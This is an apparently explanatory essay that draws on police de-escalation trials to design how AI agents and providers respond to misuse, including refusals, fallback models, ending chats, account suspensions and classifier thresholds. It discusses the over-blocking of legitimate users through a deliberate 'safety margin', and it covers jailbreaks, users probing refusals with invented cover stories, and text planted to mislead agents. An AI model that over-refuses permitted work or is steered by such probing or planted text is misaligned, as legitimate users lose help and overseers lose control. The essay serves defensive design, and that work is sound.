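City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned half of a police department's officers to a course by the company Polis Solutions, while the other half waited a year. Coders then watched body-camera footage of calls about domestic violence and intoxicated people. Trained officers were more likely to try to start a conversation, often about hobbies or relationships as the trainers had advised, and less likely to repeat commands. They also seemed slightly more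 empathetic, though that difference was borderline. But use of force followed the same trend in both groups.

A second analysis of the footage supported the finding on communication. *Artificial intelligence in police research* describes running the videos through TrustStat, an AI program that scores how officers come across. Without data on who had taken the course, the program gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calm and tone. Its scores matched the human coding only loosely, with the respect score correlating at −0.38 with repeated commands and 0.22 with empathy. Polis Solutions, which designed the course, also makes TrustStat and refused to explain how it calculates the scores. The human coding is therefore the better evidence, but both methods point to a real improvement in how officers spoke.

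McLean and his co-authors conclude that departments should use such training to improve interpersonal skills and look for other ways to reduce force. In *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, Nix, one of the co-authors, points out that force also depends on the threat, the other person's behaviour and the kinds of calls officers answer, so a courteous officer may still have to wrestle someone into handcuffs.

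### Tempe and Chicago

In Tempe, researchers randomised whole squads, which reduces mixing between trained and untrained officers. *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (White, 2024) describes a ten-hour course with five refreshers. The trial compared 109 officers who took it with 107 controls. Use of force fell in both groups, according to the University of New Haven summary of the trial, and the overall difference between them was not significant. The department gave the course in February and March 2020, just as the pandemic began to change police work. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the course with a decline that happened anyway.

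The National Policing Institute's *Slowing It Down* reports that trained officers in Tempe used fewer of the techniques most likely to hurt people and were 58 percent less likely to injure someone. So training can make force less harmful even when officers use it as often as before. *Beyond force and injuries* describes how the research team also coded body-camera footage of 476 encounters without force. Engel and Cherkauskas count the trial as evidence that training increased officers' use of de-escalation skills.

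The Chicago course, developed by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, taught officers to look beyond their first impression of a situation and consider other explanations before acting. Officers attended four four-hour sessions, several weeks apart, and the last two consisted entirely of scenarios. In a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, the training reduced use of force by 23 percent. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) also reports fewer discretionary arrests and smaller racial disparities in arrest rates.

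The table lists the six randomised trials that Engel and Cherkauskas found. The oldest tested a course called "Tact, Tactics and Trust" in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona.

| City | Course length | Force | People injured | Officers injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 16 hours | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | 8 hours | −20% | −25% | No clear change |
| Chicago | 16 hours | −23% | Not measured | −48% |
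| Tempe | 10 hours | No clear change | −58% | No clear change |
| Virginia Beach | 11 hours | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | 13 to 27 hours | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |

Chicago's figure for officer injuries is based on days off after any on-duty injury, including injuries unrelated to force, so it isn't comparable with the others.

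### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because force is rare. Suppose a trial trains half of a department's officers and the course cuts force by 20 percent. The researchers would need about 350 incidents in the untrained half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, even if every incident were independent. Louisville's officers used force on 458 people in 2018, which would give each half about 230. A single trial in a department that size therefore can't rule out a modest benefit if it finds no change.

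The length of the course explains very little of the difference in results. An eight-hour course was associated with less use of force in Indianapolis, while courses of up to 27 hours made no clear difference in Fayetteville and Tucson. The Indianapolis department had already included de-escalation in other courses and its policies. That may have made up for the course's lack of role-play, but it may also have left the course with less to add.

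Supervision is a more plausible influence, although the trials didn't test it directly. Indianapolis officers whose supervisors reinforced the training were 1.7 times as likely to report using the skills often. But officers reported both the reinforcement and their use of the skills in the same survey, and those who like the course may also be quicker to notice encouragement. Reinforcement was weak in the successful trials too, so weak supervision can't be enough on its own to make a course fail. Fewer than 15 percent of Indianapolis officers said their supervisors brought up the skills every week, and more than 40 percent in Louisville said theirs did so once a month at most.

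Untrained officers may copy trained colleagues or behave differently beside them, which would make a course look less effective than it is. This spillover was a greater risk in Virginia Beach than in trials that trained whole districts together. However, the Virginia Beach coders still found differences in how trained and untrained officers spoke, so spillover is unlikely to be the whole reason the trial found no effect on force.

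McLean and his co-authors suggest that training may reduce force only when it also reduces arrests. This fits Louisville, Indianapolis and Chicago, where both fell. But local policy could produce the same pattern, because many departments in these years discouraged minor arrests or restricted force, and either policy could reduce force. The randomised timing makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to policy, but it can't show whether officers used less force because they made fewer arrests. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar encounters in which trained and untrained officers had the same grounds for an arrest.

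The content of the courses may also matter. ICAT and the Chicago course both train officers to make decisions under pressure, while the Virginia Beach course concentrated on communication. Cincinnati's results weaken the case that decision training reduces force and communication training doesn't. Its course drew on ICAT but had no clear effect on force or injuries in a non-randomised study of 893 officers.

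The Louisville and Indianapolis evaluations both tested ICAT, and Engel and Corsaro worked on both, so they are better evidence for that programme than for de-escalation training in general. A third study of ICAT, in Camden, New Jersey, found 40 percent less serious force than in comparable departments, but its analysis of individual officers found no significant effect. Of the six courses that Engel and Cherkauskas reviewed, only ICAT and Chicago's reduced force. Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* summarises a favourable result from a stepped-wedge trial of a new national curriculum in England, which may be another course that reduces force.

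### What carries over to AI agents

The Virginia Beach finding most relevant to a response ladder is the difference between the results for communication and those for force. A provider can train its agent to refuse politely, explain its reasons and ask before accusing, then use another model to score the conversations and find that the tone has improved. A better tone would be worth having, especially for mistaken and angry users. But it would not show that anyone obtained less prohibited help or that fewer innocent users lost their accounts, so the provider has to count those outcomes separately.

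The injury results in Tempe suggest also measuring how much damage each intervention does. A provider that improves its ladder may have to intervene just as often, but do less damage each time. For example, if it replaces a suspension with a block on the one tool that a user was misusing, the user can carry on with other work.

An agent can apply the lesson of the Chicago course fairly directly by considering several explanations for an ambiguous request before choosing a response. Before it sends an email or deletes a file, it can ask what the user is trying to do. But the Chicago trial tested people who had to decide quickly under stress. A language model makes different mistakes for different reasons, so the 23 percent reduction does not predict how the same advice would affect an agent.

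Fading attitudes and weak supervision matter less for AI agents. The effects of a model's training do not fade over four months. A provider can also update every copy of its agent at once instead of relying on sergeants to repeat the lesson, though it still has to check each update.

The trials are least informative about strategic users. PERF designed ICAT for people who are behaving erratically because of mental illness, drugs, stress or a disability, and who don't have a gun. In Indianapolis, 82 percent of officers said they often used its communication skills in their latest encounter with someone in crisis, compared with 36 percent for their work in general. The main results cover everyone on whom officers used force, agitated or not, and the researchers did not estimate a separate effect for calm people who had planned what to do.

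Time is central to de-escalation because an agitated person may calm down while an officer talks, and help may arrive. But a strategic user can use the same time to work out which explanation the agent will accept. In the case of the man and his former girlfriend's mailbox, a patient reply on Monday evening might have calmed him enough to give up, but on Tuesday he was already calm. If the agent had asked which client authorised the security test, he could have invented one, and he would have learned what to include in his next attempt. A delay would have helped only if the provider had used it to find Monday's conversation or check his story.

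The outcomes differ too. These trials counted uses of force and injuries, so an encounter that ended quietly was a success by both measures. None of the trials followed people afterwards to see whether they carried out a plan. A provider that counted quiet endings would record Tuesday's conversation as a success if the man thanked the agent and left, even if he came back the following Monday under another name with a more convincing story.

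## Choosing the steps an AI agent and its provider can take

Police officers choose mainly between talking and various kinds of force, so departments had some reason to rank the choices on a single scale. An AI agent and its provider have a wider mix of responses. The agent can change the content of its replies, either can restrict a session (one conversation or task), and the provider can act on the account. Some of these responses are harsher versions of others, but many deal with different problems.

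### Responses in a single reply

If the agent asks whose mailbox is locked, a mistaken user can clear up the confusion in one sentence, but a user can just as easily give a false answer. Clarifying questions work better when the agent can check the answer, such as the name of a company that publishes rules for outside security testers.

A partial safe answer, or safe completion, gives the useful information and leaves out the part that would help someone do harm. A parent worried about a teenager's drug use could learn the signs of an overdose and when to call an ambulance, but not how to combine the drugs for a stronger effect. The agent chooses what to include mainly by considering what the reply would enable someone to do, so it relies less on guessing the user's intent.

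OpenAI announced a rule of this kind in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks or compare in detail how much harm they caused. People can still ask how the attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so a strategic user gains nothing from a better cover story. But a historian with a good reason gets the same reduced answer, even when the missing details are available elsewhere online.

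A refusal withholds the whole answer, which suits requests with no harmless part. It also lets a strategic user see within seconds that his wording failed, so he can try another.

The agent can add an offer of a legitimate alternative to any of these replies. In the mailbox case, it pointed the man to the email company's recovery page. That page is nearly as good as direct help for someone locked out of his own account, because he can use it to prove that he owns the account. It is much less useful to a former boyfriend, who would have to get past the email company's checks. The agent can therefore make the offer without deciding which of them sent the message.

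A provider can also influence replies from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering". If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the company's software can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. In a narrow set of cases, the software can stop Claude from responding at all. OpenAI typically responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the reply, and it may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

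### Restrictions on a session

Before an agent sends an email or deletes a file, it can show the user exactly what it is about to do and wait for approval. This catches misunderstandings, and also some cases in which text planted on a web page has misled the agent, because the user sees an action he never asked for. It does almost nothing to stop a user who wants the harmful result, since he will approve it. But his approval leaves a useful record, because someone who agreed to a plain description of an action can't easily call it an accident. People who see too many of these requests may stop reading them, so an agent should save them for actions that are hard to reverse.

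Withdrawing a tool removes one ability and leaves the rest of the service available. Before launching Claude's computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a computer for the user, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could make spam easier to produce and distribute. Anthropic therefore prepared an option to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse. A spammer who loses the tool can still ask Claude for text, but he has to send it himself instead of having the agent automate the work.

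Fallback means answering a flagged request with a less capable model, which reduces how much help the user gets. Anthropic used it in Claude Fable 5, which passed some flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than a refusal, and its early data showed no fallback in more than 95 percent of sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that the company was entitled to do this, but adds that the filters for cybersecurity and biology appeared quite sensitive and could frustrate users. The complaint could still be valid, because up to 50,000 in every million sessions could involve fallback, and the 95 percent figure doesn't show how many of those users had a legitimate purpose.

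Fallback only works when the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. It makes sense for advanced biology, where an older model may lack the knowledge to be dangerous. It would do little about the man and the mailbox, because a weaker model could probably help him just as well. Anthropic later extended fallback to a third area, requests related to building frontier language models, where it had first used a different safeguard. A provider can also switch models without telling the user, but this reduces the user's trust in the provider.

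### Ending a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, mainly out of concern for model welfare rather than for enforcement. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company is highly uncertain whether language models have any moral status, but wanted precautions that were easy to implement in case their welfare matters. Before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress with real users who wanted harmful content. When researchers let it end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. These behaviours mostly appeared when users persisted after repeated refusals.

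Anthropic instructs Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Claude should not do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can start another immediately. Users can also branch the ended conversation by editing and retrying their earlier messages. Anthropic allowed this so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them.

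These limits are reasonable for a welfare precaution, but they make the step weak against persistent misuse. On Monday evening, the man could have edited his earlier message to remove the mention of his former girlfriend and carried on, or started a new chat. A provider that ends conversations to prevent misuse has to record why each one ended and use that record when it judges the next conversation.

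OpenAI's plan of 30 October 2026 connects the agent's steps with the provider's. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to close a chat on its own if the user appears fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will share risky information more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI also bans accounts that it finds have broken its rules on violent activity, so a user can lose an account without repeated chat endings.

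In the announcement, OpenAI promised that the safeguards would start to roll out within weeks, but gave no date for any of them. Its help page on account restrictions now links to guidance for people whose conversation ChatGPT ended, or whose account OpenAI suspended, over concerns about violence, so both steps have probably launched. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how well they work. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing the number of chats ended.

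Anthropic and OpenAI give their models almost opposite instructions for some dangerous conversations. Anthropic wants Claude to stay when a person may be about to hurt someone, while OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be able to leave when a person keeps returning to the idea of hurting someone. Continuing the conversation may calm a user in crisis, and it gives the agent time to direct him to help. But if a user has spent weeks going over an imagined attack, each reply may make him more absorbed in it. OpenAI consulted mental health and violence prevention experts, but neither company's announcement includes evidence about what people did after a chat ended.

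A provider could reasonably use both policies if it distinguished urgency from fixation. For a user who seems close to acting, the agent would stay in the chat, stop giving any information that could help him act and keep offering ways to reach a crisis service, while the provider's staff reviewed the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. For a user who shows no urgency but keeps returning to the same violent idea, ending the chat is easier to defend.

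### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage, whereas stopping a chatbot usually just leaves the user with an unanswered question. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new booking system and has moved 600 of 1,000 when it begins to doubt that the user works there. If it stops at once, staff may not know which system is correct, and patients who have done nothing wrong, and may not know an agent is involved, may miss appointments.

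The agent can compare stopping immediately with continuing to the next safe point, where the records would be consistent again. Let *D* be the extra damage from stopping now, *H* the extra harm from continuing if the user is misusing the agent, and *p* the probability that he is. If *D* is the same whoever the user is, the agent should continue to the safe point only when

D > p × H.

Suppose stopping now would create 40 hours of repair work, and finishing the current batch for an impostor would do harm equivalent to 60 hours. If the probability *p* that the user is an impostor is 0.2, the expected harm from continuing is 12 hours, which is less than 40, so the agent should finish the batch and then stop. If new evidence raises *p* to 0.8, the expected harm rises to 48 hours and the agent should stop immediately. These numbers are invented, and no agent could estimate them precisely, but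 rough estimates are enough in some cases. For example, an agent halfway through copying a stranger's messages causes no damage by leaving the copy incomplete, so *D* is zero and it should stop as soon as it has a real doubt.

The agent may also be able to undo its work, for example by moving the clinic's 600 appointments back. Undoing is a poor choice if it takes longer than reaching a safe point, or if staff have already changed the records in the new system. Undoing can also destroy evidence. An agent that deletes stolen messages should leave a log of what it copied so the provider can find out who was affected.

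Before suspending an account, it is better for the provider to signal the agent to start nothing new, cancel whatever is pending, bring the work to a safe state and leave the user a note explaining what it did. If the provider suspends the account first, the agent may lose the access it needs to clean up, and an email it scheduled an hour earlier may still go out. The provider needs to set a short time limit for these steps and be able to cut off access without the agent's cooperation. Anthropic considers it crucial to keep the ability to prevent its models from taking action when necessary.

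Switching models halfway through a complicated job can also cause trouble, because the fallback model may misread what the first one was doing and leave the files in a worse state. The provider can avoid this by waiting for a safe point to switch, unless the next action is itself the dangerous one.

A strategic user may try to exploit an agent's reluctance to leave a mess by starting with legitimate work, introducing the prohibited part late and insisting that people will suffer unless the agent finishes. Two rules reduce this risk. The agent may use a controlled stop to restore or stabilise things, but never to complete the prohibited part, and it checks its doubts before the first action that would be hard to reverse. The designer can make both rules easier to follow by dividing long tasks into small batches that each end in a consistent state. *D* is then close to zero after each batch,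 so the agent can act on a modest suspicion without doing much damage.

### Steps on the account

Anthropic's responses to violations include warnings and, in severe cases, account termination. Its policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, also allows the company to throttle access, which means limiting how fast or how much someone can use the service. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* says the company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules, then return them to normal after a period with few or no violations. This is milder than a suspension because the account stays open, but users wrongly identified as repeat violators will get even more false positives while it lasts.

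Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or opening accounts from unsupported countries, so the total doesn't show how many accounts were banned for misuse. Banning an account doesn't have to destroy the user's work. People on Anthropic's individual plans who are banned under the usage policy can still log in to export their data, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

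Warnings work differently for businesses that build Claude into their own software through an API. Anthropic bases them on violations across the whole API account, as *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* explains. A company with thousands of customers could therefore receive a warning because of a few of them. This gives the company a reason to police its own service, but a suspension would affect everyone who relies on that service.

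A warning from OpenAI does not restrict the account, but continued violations can lead to further restrictions or permanent closure. OpenAI describes a temporary suspension as limiting access for a period. Users can appeal warnings, suspensions and closures. The company says discussing a sensitive topic does not in itself mean permanent closure. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and in October it was working on a similar alert for suspensions.

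Closing an account can affect people other than its owner. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a user describes losing an account with four years of projects after a search about a widely reported criminal case. The account also owned the workspace that the user's colleagues relied on. The user's story is unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for the closure. But closing the account that owns any shared workspace can disrupt colleagues' work, and a provider can reduce the damage by transferring ownership to one of them first.

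Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy for developers who use the Gemini API has the most orderly list of steps. Google first emails the developer to understand what they are doing and explore how to bring it within the rules. It may then limit usage, suspend access temporarily or, as a last resort for serious violations, close access permanently. The clarifying email suits developers because they usually have a product they can describe. Permanent closure is unusually severe because it can cover other Google services as well as the API.

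All three companies describe steps they *may* take, but none promises to take them in order or after a set number of violations. Their policies are closer to a force-options policy than to a fixed ladder. This discretion makes the response harder to predict for strategic users, but also for honest ones.

### Comparing the responses

The table lists what the agent can do within a reply, then restrictions on a session, then actions on the account. Most entries are judgements about how each response works, not measurements.

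| Response | What it stops | Cost to an innocent user | Can it be undone? | What a strategic user learns | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Action based on a wrong guess | One more message | Yes | What kind of explanation may work | Agent |
| Partial safe answer | The harmful details | Some missing information | Yes, with a fuller answer | Which details are off limits | Agent |
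| Refusal | One request as worded | The whole answer | Yes, with a later answer | This wording failed | Agent or provider's software |
| Legitimate alternative | Nothing by itself | A detour | Yes | Very little | Agent |
| Confirmation before actions | Accidents and some misled actions | Interruptions | Yes | Which actions count as risky | Agent or provider |
| Withdrawn tool | Misuse of that tool | Loss of one ability | Yes, but not any damage to a running task | Which tool drew attention | Provider |
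| Fallback | Help that needs the stronger model | A weaker answer | Yes | A classifier flagged the request, if the provider tells him | Provider's software |
| Ended conversation | More messages in one conversation | A lost conversation, perhaps in a crisis | Partly, by starting again | The conversation went too far | Agent or provider's software |
| Warning | Misuse by people who will heed it | Worry, and time spent appealing | Yes, if the provider also clears the record | Someone noticed, and often why | Provider |
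| Usage limits | Misuse in large volumes | Slower or less work | Yes | Roughly how much use is allowed | Provider |
| Temporary suspension | All use of the account for a time | Missed work and deadlines | Access can return, lost time can't | The account is under scrutiny | Provider |
| Closure | All further use of the account | Lost service, and perhaps lost work | Only if the provider restores it | He needs another account | Provider |

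An agent should have less authority than its provider because it usually can't see the account's history and may have misread the request. Someone could also plant text in a document to convince the agent that its user is dangerous. If the agent can only refuse or end the chat, the user loses a few minutes, but if it can close accounts, the attacker can lock people out of their work. Agents should therefore have responses that are easy to reverse and a way to ask the provider to consider anything more severe.

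### Which responses form a ladder

One response is a higher step than another if it stops at least as much misuse and burdens innocent users at least as much. If one response stops more of one kind of misuse but less of another, neither is higher, and the designer should choose between them based on the problem. This kind of ordering is called a partial order because some pairs can't be ranked.

The account steps mostly pass this test. A suspension stops everything that a usage limit stops, and closure stops it permanently. A warning belongs below both, as long as the provider also explains the harsher steps when it takes them. Similarly, refusing a request is a higher step than partly answering it, and withdrawing a tool is higher than asking for confirmation each time the agent uses it.

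The remaining responses can't be ranked in a single order. A clarifying question helps the agent choose a response, so a provider shouldn't count it as a penalty or require it before a refusal. The agent can offer an alternative alongside any other response. Fallback and tool withdrawal are separate options rather than successive steps, because fallback reduces the quality of help while withdrawing a tool prevents certain actions. Ending a conversation can stop an abusive exchange that neither fallback nor tool withdrawal would affect, but a spammer can continue in a new window.

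Lange and colleagues propose that agents distance, disengage and discourage, which raises the same issue. They describe the three as levels, but also say that none is rigidly assigned to a particular risk. In their examples, the response doesn't match the seriousness of the conduct. A student who wants help cheating in an exam gets a refusal, while someone who asks how to carry out an acid attack gets corrective feedback meant to dissuade him. An agent should refuse in the second case too, so feedback has to be added to refusal rather than placed above or below it as a separate step.

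Distancing is the least useful of the three against misuse. A cooler tone may show an abusive user that he has gone too far, but a strategic user can ignore it, and a distressed one may take it as rejection. Lange and colleagues warn that sudden changes can be jarring, and recommend gradual transitions or a short explanation. They also note that general-purpose agents have no clearly defined role, so it is hard to decide what behaviour to expect of a user.

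A designer therefore needs several short ladders and a way to choose among them. If a script is sending thousands of flagged requests an hour, the provider should limit the script's usage before considering the tone of the replies. A biology student who trips a sensitive filter may need only fallback to a weaker model, or verified access if the work requires the stronger one. If a user insults the agent for an hour but requests nothing prohibited, ending the conversation is enough, and the provider has no reason to withdraw a tool.

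Responses from different ladders can also apply at once. On Monday evening, the agent could have refused to open the mailbox and offered the recovery page, while the provider blocked the man's account from using the agent's browser on that email service. He could still have used the agent for his job. On Tuesday, the agent would have been unable to open the mailbox even if his polite message had convinced it that he was a security tester.

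## Setting the thresholds for moving up

A provider with several short ladders still has to decide how much evidence justifies each step. A fixed ladder relies on a count of violations, or strikes, and a nurse who has asked three questions about overdoses can have the same count as a man who has tried three times to get into his ex-girlfriend's mailbox.

### What a strike count merges

A strike count merges severity, confidence and persistence into one number. Severity is how much harm the request would do if it succeeded. Confidence is how likely the request is to be misuse. Persistence is how often the same person tries again.

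The nurse is asking about overdoses, which can kill, so severity is high. Confidence is low because most people who ask about them have an ordinary reason, and her persistence means little because she asks as part of her job. The man's request threatens one woman's privacy, and perhaps her safety. Confidence is high, since he said on Monday whose mailbox it was, and his persistence suggests that refusals alone won't stop him.

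*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. Claude records separately whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether it refused. A provider that stores these details can weigh them differently for each step of the ladder. If it keeps only a running total, nobody can tell later whether a user's three strikes were for attempted fraud or for questions about medicine.

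### The decision rule

A step is worth taking when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to do to an innocent user:

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Here *p* is again the probability of misuse, *H* is now the harm the step averts if the user is malicious, and *C* is what the step costs him if he is innocent. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + H).

A step that burdens innocent users little and prevents a lot of harm has a low threshold. Severity raises *H*, and *p* is the level of confidence. Persistence can raise both, because repeated attempts may be evidence of intent and because someone who keeps trying will do more harm if the provider does not intervene.

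Providers can easily overstate *H*. If the agent has already refused a request, the refusal prevented that harm, so *H* should include only the harm from later attempts that would have succeeded without the suspension. It should be lower still if the user has a spare account. Providers also tend to understate *C*, because they don't see a suspended user's missed deadline or the colleagues who were waiting for his work.

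Anthropic sometimes wants Claude to decline a request that only one sender in a million would misuse. Under the rule, this is justified only if refusing that one sender prevents about a million times as much harm as refusing an innocent user causes. That is plausible for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but for very little else.

### Three flags with two meanings

Suppose a provider has a million users, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000 people, are malicious. Its classifier flags 60 percent of the malicious users' conversations and 1 percent of everyone else's. The provider looks at each user's last three conversations and picks out the people with three flags in a row:

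- malicious users: 1,000 × 0.6³ = 216
- everyone else: 999,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 1

So 216 of the 217 people with three flags are malicious, or 99.5 percent.

Now suppose that 2 percent of the users, or 20,000 people, are security professionals. The classifier flags 30 percent of their conversations, because testing a client's defences looks much like attacking them. Another 20,000 × 0.3³ = 540 innocent people then have three flags. Malicious users now make up 216 of the 757 people with three flags, or about 29 percent.

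To apply the decision rule, the provider has to measure the harm a step does to innocent users and the harm it prevents on the same scale. Suppose a warning does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents 20 units of harm from a malicious one, while a suspension does 50 and prevents 100. The warning is then justified when the probability that the user is malicious is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8 percent, and the suspension when it is above 50 ÷ 150, or 33 percent. At a probability of 99.5 percent, the provider could justify either step, but at 29 percent it could justify only the warning.

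| Flags in a row | Chance of misuse without the professionals | Chance of misuse with them | Best response with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | Neither step |
| 2 | 78% | 16% | Warning |
| 3 | 99.5% | 29% | Warning |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 44% | Suspension |

The 33 percent threshold comes from comparing a suspension with doing nothing. A provider that could send a warning instead should compare the suspension with the warning. The suspension averts 80 more units of harm than the warning but does 49 more units of harm to an innocent user, so it is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 49 ÷ (49 + 80), or 38 percent. At 35 percent, a suspension is better than doing nothing but worse than a warning.

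Repeated flags often aren't fresh evidence. A user who rewords one request five times in ten minutes may set off the classifier five times for the same reason, and the provider should count those flags as little more than one. The last row of the table seems to show that a provider can wait for a fourth flag and then suspend, but that relies on each flag being fresh evidence.

Some professionals also get flagged more often than others. Suppose 3,000 of them test clients' defences all day, and the classifier flags them as often as it flags malicious users. They will outnumber the malicious users three to one at any number of flags, so *p* can never rise above 25 percent. More flags from the same classifier can't separate the two groups, so the provider needs other evidence, such as a contract with the client or a record of what the user did with an earlier answer.

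Verified access, which gives wider permissions to users who prove who they are and what work they do, is one way to make flags on other users stronger evidence of misuse. If nine in ten of the 20,000 professionals in the main example were verified and the provider judged them separately, only 54 of the remaining 2,000 would have three flags. Three flags on an unverified user would then mean an 80 percent chance of misuse. Some malicious users would get verified under false pretences, so the provider would still have to monitor the verified group.

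The invented 1 percent rate is realistic as an average. Zhang and colleagues report that at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude's self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may make the same mistakes. The false-positive rate can also be much higher for some groups than the average. If professionals have 2 percent of the innocent conversations, and the classifier flags 30 percent of theirs and 0.4 percent of the rest, the average is still about 1 percent. A provider that wants to suspend users based on flags therefore has to measure false positives separately for groups whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

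### When to skip steps

Like most police policies, the decision rule allows skipping steps. If *p* and *H* are both high, a first offence can justify a suspension or a closed account. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for the use of its tools to help commit violence, and it aims to revoke access as soon as it determines that a user has committed a bannable offence. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, so the company has usually revised *p* before it takes the most severe step.

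Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity requests help show where skipping steps makes sense. The table gives the company's policy for Claude Fable 5 when it restored access to the model in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block it until Anthropic can identify legitimate users better |
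| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, studying captured malware | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, whereas high-risk uses are part of a security professional's ordinary work. Anthropic says that whether a high-risk use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

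A detailed request for working ransomware is highly dangerous and has few innocent explanations, so it can justify skipping the warning. A request to break into a company's network may be just as dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence of bad intent. The agent should refuse if it can't confirm that the user is authorised, and the provider should not act against the account without other evidence. Even a request in the prohibited category doesn't prove bad intent, because Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things in that category, such as testing whether an intruder could evade security software.

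### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks a large share of requests that it considers low-risk, as the third row of the table shows. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". With this margin, a slight misjudgment by the classifier is less likely to let a harmful request through. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and one that gets only a little way past the classifier may reach nothing worse than the harmless requests in the margin.

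Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. A further update in June made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

By the decision rule, a wide safety margin can be reasonable for blocking requests. A block does little harm to an innocent user, especially if a weaker model answers instead, so the threshold is low. But a flag from that margin is poor grounds for a penalty and shouldn't count as a strike, because the provider set the classifier to catch requests that are probably innocent.

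Changes to the margin also make strike counts inconsistent over time. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier to allow more harmless questions, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If a provider had counted those fallbacks as strikes, its ladder would have become much more lenient without anyone deciding to change it. A student might have collected five strikes in July for questions that brought none in August. Providers should therefore record which version of a classifier raised each flag, and reassess old flags when they replace it.

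### A severity score that staff can only raise

Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The scale rates techniques, and a provider would need a different one for users, but the way it combines a formula with human judgement is useful for a response ladder. The levels run from 0 to 4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score the technique on

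- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and
- how easily an attacker could find it.

The sum gives a provisional level. If the technique lets an attacker do no more than existing tools would, the scoring stops and the level is 0.

The comparison with existing tools can change a rating from severe to 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If a model finds it today, the rating is 0, because every security scanner can detect it. The harm prevented by a step against a user depends on the same comparison, so suspending him prevents very little if he could get the same help from a search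 engine.

Staff can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This rule prevents a company from lowering a high rating after the formula has produced it, but not from giving low scores in the first place. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outside testers report, and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. A scale shared by several companies would make self-serving scores easier to spot. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed such a scale in November, modelled on the standard system for rating software flaws.

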